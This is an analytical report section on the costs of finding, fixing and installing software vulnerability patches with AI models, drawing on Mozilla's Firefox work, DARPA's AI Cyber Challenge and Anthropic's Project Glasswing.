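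The lead also disappears if a developer publishes a leading model's weights or a thief steals them. And some dangerous capabilities may not need much computing. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Training it took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from the same year. Similar specialised models could help someone develop a biological weapon, and a small group could afford to train them.

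In fields that strongly favour offence, even a large lead may not be enough. A very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Biology has no equivalent of scanning a program before launch and removing its flaws. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend that governments watch for capabilities of this kind and prepare ways to restrict their spread, instead of relying on better models for defence.

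## The cost of finding and fixing software flaws

A scan with an AI agent gives a software owner a list of suspected flaws. Someone still has to check each one, fix the real flaws and release the fixes, so cheaper scanning lowers only part of the cost of defence. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides the process into five steps and assigns a cost to each.

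### From suspicion to released fix

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a flaw in the Firefox browser that let a web page overflow a 16-bit number in the layout code by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table. Fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it crashes, had missed the flaw for years.

The first cost, C_G, covers generating candidate flaws. An AI agent reads the layout code, perhaps many times, and reports that a number might overflow. C_G is the number of runs times the price of the tokens in each run, plus the cost of tools and computers. C_V covers validation, which means building a page that triggers the overflow and checking that nobody has already reported it. C_I covers proof of impact, which means finding out what an attacker could do with the flaw. C_R covers preparing the fix, which includes a patch, a test and an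 explanation for reviewers. The last cost, C_T, falls on the maintainers, the people responsible for the code, who decide how urgent the flaw is, review the patch and release it.

If N is the number of candidate reports and π the share of them that describe real vulnerabilities, then

Cost per accepted fix = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N × π)

The formula leaves out C_I, although some defenders need proof of impact to decide what to fix first. Mozilla's engineers mostly do without that proof. They rate a flaw as serious if it causes certain kinds of memory error, and assume that a determined attacker could exploit it. The formula also assumes that every confirmed vulnerability gets fixed. If maintainers fix only half of them, the cost of each fix includes finding and checking two vulnerabilities.

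Written per report, the same formula shows how false alarms affect the cost. Let g be the cost of generating one report, v the cost of checking it, and r and t the costs of preparing and releasing one fix. The cost per accepted fix is then

(g + v)/π + r + t

If one report in five describes a real vulnerability, the defender pays for five reports and five checks per fix, but only one patch and one release.

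### Measured and assumed costs

Anthropic reports that one campaign of a thousand runs with Mythos Preview cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including an old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. Pesoli and colleagues therefore divide the total cost by the number of findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the average is at most $417 to $833 per finding.

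An earlier campaign gives a better idea of how many reports a defender has to check. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox within two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The model scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports, or 5.1 for each accepted vulnerability.

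According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla fixed more than 100 of the bugs that Claude had found, so most of the other 90 reports evidently described real bugs that did not threaten security. Mozilla had also encouraged Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without validating each one. The share of 22 in 112 therefore measures how many reports engineers had to read per security flaw, and is weak evidence of how often the model was wrong.

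Anthropic did not publish the cost of the Firefox scan, and neither company published the hours that engineers spent on the reports. Pesoli and colleagues assume values for the missing figures, and the table lists these separately from the published ones.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview campaign of 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | Measured by Anthropic |
| Cost per Mythos Preview finding | At most $417 to $833 | Calculated, assuming 24 to 48 findings |
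| Firefox reports and accepted vulnerabilities | 112 and 22 | Measured |
| Generation cost per accepted Firefox vulnerability | $227 to $909 | Assumes a scan cost of $5,000 to $20,000 |
| Validation cost per accepted Firefox vulnerability | $255 to $2,545 | Assumes 0.5 to 2 hours per report at $100 to $250 an hour |
| Crude Firefox exploit in a weakened test browser | About $2,000 | Measured: about $4,000 for two successes |

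Pesoli and colleagues describe their derived ranges as orientation exercises. They also warn that most published campaigns come from wealthy organisations with strong reasons to report success, so the typical campaign may be less productive. They give no dollar figure for preparing or releasing a fix, the last two steps of their model.

### Why cheaper searching saves so little

Suppose that generation costs $500 per accepted vulnerability and validation costs $1,400, both within these ranges, for a total of $1,900. If generation became ten times cheaper, the total would fall by only 24%, to $1,450. Even if generation were free, the total would fall by just 26%, because engineers would still have to check the reports.

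The percentage saving shrinks further once the defender pays for the fix. If preparing, reviewing and releasing the fix takes ten hours at $150 an hour, the total rises to $3,400. The same tenfold fall in generation cost then lowers that total by 13%. The ten hours are an assumption, and a change deep inside a browser could take much longer.

Raising the share of reports that describe real vulnerabilities would save more than making each report cheaper. The technology website devtake repeats Anthropic's figures from May 2026, in which 1,587 of 1,752 assessed findings (90.6%) were real. In the $1,900 example, each report costs about $373 to generate and check. If 90.6% of those reports described real vulnerabilities and the cost per report stayed the same, the cost per vulnerability would drop to about $410.

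That comparison favours the newer model, because the Firefox reports went to Mozilla largely unfiltered, whereas any filtering before the later assessment would have had its own cost. Outsiders also cannot check the figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem and says he cannot explain something in the data. Still, the arithmetic shows that a large fall in defence costs could come from fewer false alarms. Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4, on its code and found that false alarms made them impractical at scale.

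For open-source projects, it also matters who checks the reports. An outsider can generate reports for a few hundred dollars, while a volunteer may spend an evening working out how unfamiliar code behaves before rejecting one. Pesoli and colleagues argue that whoever runs the scan should also pay to validate the flaw and draft a patch before contacting the maintainers. Those steps would still cost money, but organisations that can afford them would pay. Pesoli and colleagues suggest judging such work by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

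### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested how much of this sequence machines could do alone. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven autonomous systems searched real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11 of them.

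In the semifinal a year earlier, competitors' systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). Between the two rounds, the share of planted flaws found rose from 37% to 86%, and the share patched rose from 25% to 68%. Most of the gain in patching came from finding more flaws, since the share of found flaws that were successfully patched rose only from 68% to 80%.

DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* applies this figure to any successful submission, such as an input that proves a flaw, a patch, or a judgement on someone else's bug report, so it is not the average cost of a fix. The seven teams together spent $359,000 during the final, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. A single defender would pay less, because the teams were all searching the same code. Neither the $152 nor the $8,300 includes the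 two years of development.

Only $82,000 of the $359,000 was spent on language models, and the rest was spent on other computing. If model prices alone had been ten times lower, the total would have been 21% lower. The cost of even a fully automatic process therefore falls more slowly than the price of AI.

Human work resumed after the competition, when outside engineers reproduced all 27 candidate real-world issues before contacting the projects (Woeste, *Hack to the Future*). Some were not security problems by the projects' own standards. For example, the developers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, tell users to expect any kind of exception, so an exception does not count as a vulnerability. Woeste suggests that future systems read such policies before reporting anything.

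In later campaigns, the finalist FuzzingBrain found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and patched 36. The winner, Team Atlanta, found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, and nine had fixes when Woeste wrote. Cybersecurity Dive reports that finalists found 83 vulnerabilities in a follow-on programme that ended in March 2026 and paid them at most $10,000 per project. That figure doesn't show how much the teams or maintainers spent.

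### Whether automatic patches are correct

A patch can stop a known attack without repairing the flaw. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is an analysis of the challenge by a team that included competitors. The team gave the planted flaws, and inputs that triggered them, to two simpler AI agents that both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One agent's patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, and the other's for 57. Human reviewers then found no correct patch for 20 of the first agent's 53 flaws (38%) and 26 of the second's 57 (46%).

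Some of the bad patches hid the symptom, for example by limiting how often a faulty loop could run. Others closed one route to a flaw and left another open, or changed the program's behaviour in ways its tests did not cover. One patch stopped a crash by deleting the code that released memory, so the program leaked memory instead.

The experiment also gives a rare measurement of the cost of checking. The two agents used $341 of model time, while the manual review took two person-weeks, or 80 hours, which would cost $8,000 to $20,000 at the hourly rates that Pesoli and colleagues assume. For each of the 64 correct results, the model cost about $5 and the review $125 to $313. Making the model ten times cheaper would save less than 4% of the total. The reviewers were doing research and may have been more careful than a busy maintainer, but a less careful review would have let some of the bad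 patches through.

The complete systems in the final did not solve this problem. Zhang, Park and colleagues put the accuracy of submitted patches at 84% for Team Atlanta and 79% for the runner-up, but only 32% and 23% for the third- and fourth-placed teams. One team reached 100%, perhaps partly because it ran further tests on its patches and discarded suspicious ones.

Newer models write better patches, but how much better depends on the test. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 historical bugs from 84 projects in several programming languages. After an agent had patched a bug, they checked whether the known crash still occurred, then ran tests that the original developers had added with their own fix. The table compares three Claude models on the same bugs.

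| Model | Stopped the known crash | Passed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

With the newest model, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash still failed the developers' tests. In one example from the study, the range function in PHP, a language for building websites, crashed on certain mixtures of inputs. A patch could prevent the crash by rejecting all mixed inputs. But PHP is supposed to accept some of them, such as a number and a piece of text containing a number, so the patch would break websites that rely on them.

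A patch that fails these tests may still close the security hole, so 60.7% probably understates how often the model removed the vulnerability. The figure is a better guide to whether maintainers would accept the patch, which is what matters for the cost of a released fix. In a more damaging example from *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a model's patch for a login-bypass flaw passed the security test but disrupted normal logins. High patching scores on benchmarks that rely on automatic checks, such as the 90% on BountyBench, may therefore include some patches that no maintainer would release.

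Le and colleagues also found that when they told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, the share of C and C++ bugs whose crash it stopped rose from 72% to 92%. The share whose fixes passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%. Owners already know how to build their software, so they can give an agent this help with little effort.

AI companies have begun to offer patching as a product, usually with a person making the final decision. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, each reviewed by human researchers. The same month, OpenAI announced Aardvark, which attaches a proposed patch to each finding for a person to review. In 2026, according to devtake's account of Anthropic's figures, users patched 2,100 vulnerabilities through Claude Security in three weeks. These counts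 show that people use the tools, but calculating the cost of a correct fix would also require the number of rejected or faulty patches and the hours spent on review.

### Mozilla's 423 fixes

Mozilla, a well-equipped defender using such tools, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, up from roughly 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of these for a single release, Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 internally, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models, and a third with older techniques such as fuzzing.

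Mozilla had started with public models. After fixing the first bugs that Anthropic sent in February, its engineers built a system on top of their existing fuzzing infrastructure and ran it with Claude Opus 4.6. For each suspected flaw, the agent writes and runs a test case, and it drops any flaw it cannot reproduce. This automates much of the validation. Other parts of the system remove duplicates and track each bug until the fix is released. When Mozilla gained access to Mythos Preview, it only had to swap the model.

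People still wrote and reviewed the fixes. More than 100 contributed code, while others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla describes long days over several months but gives no costs. As an illustration, if 100 people each spent 40 hours on the April fixes at $100 to $250 an hour, labour would have cost about $950 to $2,400 per fix. That is similar to the assumed validation cost and probably well above the price of the model runs.

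The number of fixes rose roughly 17-fold, but each fix did not necessarily become 17 times cheaper, because Mozilla also used more labour. Nobody outside Mozilla knows how much more. The first months may also have yielded unusually many flaws, because the new models were searching code that had accumulated undiscovered flaws for decades, including one that was 20 years old. Mozilla says it has not yet found all of these older flaws.

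Mozilla may have gotten some of its cheapest protection from an older change. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, by altering shared objects called prototypes. Mozilla froze the prototypes instead of fixing each escape separately. It later saw in its logs that the AI agents had tried this route many times and failed. Such a change blocks a whole class of attacks but would appear as only one item in a count of released fixes.

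Few open-source projects have Mozilla's staff or testing equipment. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for only 97 of them, according to a dashboard quoted in Openwall (2026).

### A curve or a few points

An experience curve requires the unit cost of the same product at several levels of cumulative use, and none of these cases provides that. The AI Cyber Challenge has results from two dates, but the $152 figure applies only to the final. The semifinal also had stricter rules. Systems ran in a tightly restricted environment and could submit patches only for flaws that they had themselves proved. The final removed both limits, so part of the improvement may be due to easier conditions.

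Engineering failures also complicate the comparison. Zhang, Park and colleagues found that basic techniques could solve about half of the final's problems, and that a system applying them reliably would have finished in the top three. Two of the three leading systems stopped working partway through. A team could have done considerably better by preventing such failures, even with the same methods for finding and fixing flaws.

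Le and colleagues do hold the bugs and the agent software constant. They tested three models, and the success rate on the developers' tests rose by a factor of 1.39 from the oldest to the newest, which was released about a year later. If a person reviews every proposed patch, the number of reviews per acceptable patch falls 28%, from 2.3 to 1.6. But this measures the effect of a newer model, not of experience gained by fixing earlier bugs. The newest model also belongs to a more expensive class than the other two, although model time costs little compared with human review.

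Mozilla's experience suggests that defenders improve through both time and use. Its engineers learned to filter reports by working with Opus 4.6, and a newer model, Mythos Preview, then made every part of their system more effective. A defender who had waited for Mythos Preview would still have had to build the rest of the system. Mozilla improved its system and changed its models during the same few months, so its fixes cannot be used to measure how much each contributed.

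### A range for d

There are so few comparable costs that any value of d, the yearly rate at which defence costs fall, is a judgement. The next table applies three sets of assumptions to the $3,400 fix. All three assume that the price of AI work falls tenfold a year, so the cost of generation drops from $500 to about $160 in six months. They differ in how much human work AI replaces.

| Cost per released fix | At the start | Low, after 6 months | Middle, after 6 months | High, after 6 months |
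|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating candidates | $500 | $160 | $160 | $160 |
| Validating them | $1,400 | $1,400 | $980 | $470 |
| Preparing, reviewing and releasing the fix | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,270 | $1,000 |
| Total | $3,400 | $3,060 | $2,410 | $1,630 |
| d, per year | | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| R is multiplied by (constant attack costs) | | 1.11 | 1.41 | 2.09 |

In the low case, human work costs as much as before. This would fit a project that receives more reports but no help checking them, or a defender without access to the withheld model. In the middle case, the cost of validation halves in a year, and the cost of fixing and releasing falls by 28% a year, as the number of reviews per acceptable patch did in Le and colleagues' tests. The high case assumes that report quality jumps, though by somewhat less than Anthropic's figures suggest, and that the cost of fixing and releasing falls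 by a third. An owner like Mozilla might achieve that once, when it first combines a new model with a good testing system, but probably not every six months.

The middle value seems most plausible for a defender who can use the best models during the delay, and the low value for most volunteer projects. If attack costs fall at 0.8 a year, the middle rate for attacks, a six-month delay would multiply R by 0.74 in the low case, 0.95 in the middle case and 1.40 in the high case. R would therefore be slightly worse in the middle case, even though the cost of a fix would fall by 29%.

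These are costs per released fix, whereas D is the cost per attack prevented. Pesoli and colleagues cite the security firm VulnCheck's finding that, by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued that year. At that rate, a defender who cannot tell which flaws matter spends about $340,000 on fixes for each flaw that attackers would have used. If the 1% share stays constant, it does not affect the multiplier. If defenders learn to pick out the dangerous flaws first, D could fall much faster than the cost of a fix. Proof of impact, the step that Mozilla skips, might then be worth paying for.

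## Getting fixes installed before attackers catch up

A fix doesn't protect a computer until someone installs it. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, date the patch to two months before the attack and about a month before anyone publicly demonstrated the exploit. WannaCry still hit hundreds of thousands of machines and caused more than $4 billion in losses. The owners of those machines could already download the patch for free, so making it cheaper would not have helped them.

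### A half-life for unpatched systems

A simple model gives the share of unpatched systems a half-life, like that of a radioactive material. If a share n of systems never gets the fix and the others install it with a half-life of h days, the share still exposed t days after release is

u = n + (1 − n) × 0.5^(t/h)

Coverage is 1 − u, where u is the share of systems still exposed. If every system eventually gets the fix and the number still waiting for it halves every 60 days, 12.5% of systems remain exposed after 180 days. If a tenth never get the fix and the rest follow the same half-life, 21% remain exposed. The 60-day half-life is an assumption, and real half-lives differ greatly between products and owners.

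The installation period begins only when the fix comes out. The last column of the table assumes developers need 90 days to produce the fix, while the other two assume they release it on the day someone finds the flaw.

| Days since someone found the flaw | Exposed if everyone installs the fix | Exposed if a tenth never do | Exposed if a tenth never do and the fix takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
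| 60 | 50% | 55% | 100% |
| 120 | 25% | 33% | 74% |
| 180 | 12.5% | 21% | 42% |
| 360 | 1.6% | 11% | 14% |

Delaying attackers can raise the cost-exchange ratio R much more than falling unit costs do. Suppose that without a restriction, attackers would get a model that can exploit a flaw when the fix has been out for 60 days and 55% of systems are still exposed. If a restriction delays them by another 180 days, only 16% are still exposed when they get it. An attacker who tries systems at random then needs 3.5 times as many attempts per success, so A rises 3.5-fold. If the defender spends mostly on developing the fix, D also falls, because the same money now blocks 84% of attempts instead of 45%. Together, these changes raise R 6.6-fold. Six months of falling costs at the middle rate for software fixes would multiply R by 1.41 if attack costs stayed constant.

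However, attackers can often scan the internet for machines running the old version instead of choosing targets at random. In that case, A hardly changes, and the benefit is fewer victims, which R does not measure.

The gain also shrinks with each further month of delay. A second delay of 180 days would lower the exposed share only from 16% to 11%, and even a much longer one would not bring it below 10%, because that share of systems never gets the fix. Most importantly, the gain applies only to flaws that someone has found and fixed before the attackers arrive.

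### New flaws keep arriving

Companies release fixes continually, so a typical system is missing several. With a 60-day half-life, a fix takes 87 days on average to reach a system (60 divided by 0.693). If ten relevant fixes come out every 30 days, a typical system is missing about 29 at any moment.

Suppose AI then doubles the flow to 20. The number of missing fixes rises towards 58, reaching 54 within 180 days. The owner could keep it at 29 only by cutting the half-life from 60 to 30 days. Users can therefore end a head start with more known holes in their systems than they began with, because defenders used the time to find flaws.

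Software flaws exist before anyone finds them, but a published fix shows attackers where to look. Ament and colleagues' Firefox exploits, for example, started from such fixes. Finding a flaw early helps defenders if attackers would soon have found it anyway, but if attackers would have missed it, finding it raises the danger until most users have updated.

Assuming a constant half-life is also optimistic, because it implies that staff install twice as many updates when twice as many arrive. An IT department that can test 40 updates a month but receives 60 falls another 20 behind every month. Vendors can help by bundling many fixes into one package, as Microsoft does with its monthly Windows updates.

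### Project Glasswing as a head start

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows what defenders did with a head start. The launch post, *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

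Anthropic widened access in two steps. In June, it admitted 150 more organisations, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026), bringing the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). On 6 October, it merged the project into a programme with three tiers of access. Infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws are among those who can apply for the first tier (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*).

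CNA reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code found about 5,500 more up to October. More than 33,000 of the total were high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, an Italian news article, adds that the organisations had released just over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the number of flaws. The figures come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. One patch can repair several flaws, so the share repaired may be above 7%.

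Outsiders can follow the open-source part more closely because Anthropic publishes a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes its figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
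| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. Over these 164 days, maintainers fixed about 3.2 flaws a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The backlog may include false alarms that need no fix, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic had found 37,966 candidate flaws by November and had not yet reported most of them.

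In its first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. It reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can only include flaws patched by 22 May, so it leaves out those that took longer and is probably too low.

### Disputed counts

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, based on entries in Anthropic's public ledger, and calls the result a staggering failure. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the same number. That number is probably too low. VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) to Anthropic, although a flaw can get a CVE before it has a fix. The dashboard's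 count of 629 includes every fix Anthropic knows of and may still miss some that maintainers released quietly.

VulnCheck also points out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. But Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so changes over a few weeks are weak evidence of how fast maintainers work. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger had not changed between 22 May and the week before his September post.

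The number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in the same period because Anthropic cleaned up its list. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck instead treats the increase as a further warning that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaw first. Flaws already known to others are counted as "withdrawn", a category that also covers other cases and grew from 245 to 419. Outsiders may therefore be rediscovering some of these flaws, but far fewer than VulnCheck's argument implies.

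Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, which VulnCheck takes as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The low number is equally consistent with owners having used a head start to fix the flaws before attackers could exploit them. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many of the flaws attackers would have found without Anthropic.

### Was the head start long enough?

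Whether fixes were installed in time depends on how soon others had a model comparable to Mythos Preview. OpenAI had one almost at once. On AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, as ITPro reported in *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. For finding flaws, at least, a comparable model arrived sooner than that. The open-weight GLM-5.3 appeared in August, about four months after Mythos Preview, though it remained well behind at exploitation.

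By comparison with those four months, the security vendor Tuskira estimated that three to five months pass between a private report to a maintainer and a company installing the fix, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. The maintainer has to write the patch, security databases and scanners have to pick it up, and the company has to test it. Testing alone commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages. Tuskira made the estimate by adding up the typical length of each stage, not by observing when companies installed these particular fixes.

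On that estimate, a fix for a flaw reported on launch day would have reached companies between early July and early September, shortly before or after GLM-5.3's release. But Anthropic sent at least two-thirds of its reports after 22 May, and even at the fastest estimated pace, those fixes would have reached companies at about the time of the release or later. If defenders take four months on average to install a fix and attackers take four months on average to find a substitute model, Commey's formula gives the defender at best an even chance of finishing first, however long the restriction lasts.

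Tuskira's figures for the spring need two qualifications. It put the patched share at about 6%, which is a lower bound, since some maintainers do not announce their fixes. It also treated all 1,596 reported flaws as verified, whereas Anthropic's May update says that 1,129 reports had gone out unvetted. Tuskira calculated that Anthropic reported about 16.5 flaws for every one that maintainers visibly fixed. From then until November, the ratio was about 6.6 to one by the dashboard's figures. (The later figure is somewhat flattering, because Anthropic removed duplicates from its total in November.)

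The usual disclosure rules add to the delay. Anthropic, like most of the industry, keeps a flaw private for 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes out before then, for about 45 days after the patch. This gives users time to update, but many companies don't start serious work on a flaw until a public advisory appears. About 95% of the flaws had no public advisory when Tuskira took its snapshot.

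### The backlog of 2026

Glasswing accounts for only a small part of the work that reached IT departments in 2026. The number of vulnerabilities published that year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, according to figures collected in *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). VulnCheck's 442 Glasswing entries make up about 0.5% of the slightly lower total that VulnCheck counts. Glasswing's real share must be larger, because its partners also publish fixes for their own products under their own names.

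Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July release. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found. In the half-life model, the bank was paying to raise the installation rate. That can cost more than developing the fix, because a developer pays once to write a patch, but every company that uses the software pays to test and install it.

Patching quickly has its own risks. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US National Security Agency and the US Federal Aviation Administration within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite a Wall Street Journal report that linked the outages to the rush to patch. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that an update caused each outage. Updates can certainly cause outages, as a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024, disrupting airports around the world.

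D should include the expected cost of outages caused by updates. Suppose a company installs 50 updates a month without testing them, and one in 500 causes an outage that costs $200,000. Outages would cost it an average of $20,000 a month. A company that tests each update for a month avoids most of that loss but stays exposed during that month, while attackers may be studying the published fix.

Companies can escape part of this trade-off by deciding which systems to patch first. Tuskira gives the example of a company with 1,200 copies of the web server nginx, which has a critical flaw. Three copies need emergency treatment, because the rest lack the vulnerable feature, cannot be reached by outsiders, or are protected by a firewall. If the company patches these three with a half-life of five days, each has a 1.6% chance of still being exposed after a month, compared with 71% at a half-life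 of 60 days. The other copies can wait until the patch has been properly tested.

Many companies have moved in this direction. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), a manager at the consulting firm Accenture said that about 80% of early conversations with clients were about patching faster, but six months later about 80% were about rethinking the whole approach. Prioritising has a weakness, though, because AI models can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, so a backlog of flaws that each seemed harmless may be dangerous.

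It is unclear whether the worst is over. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said in November that the flood of patches showed signs of peaking. Days later, a British newspaper quoted Anthropic's deputy security chief as saying that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away. Both could be right about what they can observe, since Torvalds sees the patches sent to one very large project and Anthropic knows how many flaws it has found but not reported.

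The evidence on attacks is mixed. According to ITPro, Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches found that exploiting software flaws has overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into a victim's systems, so slow patching matters more than it used to. But Hendrix and Faler mention that the security firm Dataminr questions whether the feared wave of breaches is arriving.

### Organisations that patch late

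Organisations patch at very different speeds, which an average half-life doesn't show. Suppose 30% of them patch with a half-life of 10 days, 60% with a half-life of 90 days, and 10% never patch. After 60 days, 48% of systems are still exposed, close to the 50% in the simplest model, where every organisation has a half-life of 60 days. After 180 days, 25% are still exposed, twice as many as in that model, with almost none of them in the fastest group.

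Organizations that rely on old software, have few security staff and struggle to install updates promptly are what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations". According to British government figures they cite, only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

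Large, wealthy organisations have this problem too. In March 2017, the American credit agency Equifax received a warning about a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications. Its staff finished patching within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and took the records of about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July. Equifax had not acted on an internal audit from years earlier that recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of its systems. A cheaper patch or a better model for finding flaws would not have protected an application that the company had forgotten.

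For most such organisations, neglect used to be a fairly reasonable risk. Attacks needed skilled people, who were far outnumbered by vulnerable companies, and many targets were not worth their time. Murphy and Stone argue that AI undermines this protection because it lets attackers automate work that used to need a person, brings in less skilled attackers and makes culprits harder to identify. If an attack costs $11,000, attacking a small firm that would pay a $5,000 ransom loses money. Once AI does the expert's share of the work and the cost drops to $1,300, the same attack is profitable, even though nothing about the firm has changed.

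Victims can also lose far more than the attacker gains. WannaCry's victims paid about $250,000 in ransom, a tiny fraction of the damage. Because much of the harm from a breach falls on customers, a company may rationally spend less on security than would be best for everyone.

Murphy and Stone therefore doubt that analyses of the balance between attack and defence apply to these organisations. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that defenders eventually benefit from higher investment depends on defenders investing. A company that ignores a cheap defence gains nothing when that defence gets cheaper. Companies tend to raise their security budgets only after a successful attack, so a delay without one might not prompt much preparation.

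One counterargument is that attackers spare most victims to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone think this restraint will weaken as attackers multiply, since each would have to trust the others to hold back. Attackers also misjudge the damage they will do. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said it had not meant to cause shortages.

### Who should get access first

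The case for restricted early access is strongest for the makers of widely used software. A flaw in an operating system or browser exposes millions of users, who cannot repair it themselves, and the developer needs time to check the report, write a patch and distribute it. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but cures nobody. In 2025 they had proposed a scheme very similar to Glasswing that included several of its eventual partners.

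They also acknowledge that restrictions keep useful models from other people, divide organisations into those with access and those without, and make it hard for outsiders to verify a developer's claims about its model. OpenAI has argued for wider distribution with graduated safeguards.

Another objection to restricting access is that defenders learn by using the model. About 200 organisations gain this experience, while the excluded defenders are still beginners when the capability reaches attackers.

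Defenders can practise on public models, which weakens this objection. Customers of Claude Security, for example, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 and patched flaws faster than open-source projects did. Anthropic says this is largely because these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects depend on volunteers. It has also offered other security teams the tools that it and its partners built around Mythos Preview, including software that maps a codebase and sorts the findings.

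Ee and Kraprayoon argue that giving more organisations access to a model isn't enough, because access does little for a hospital or water company that lacks the staff to use it. They propose a public programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Governments would first decide whom to help. They could choose services such as water and electricity, whose failure would do the most harm, or security providers and cloud companies that can protect many customers at once.

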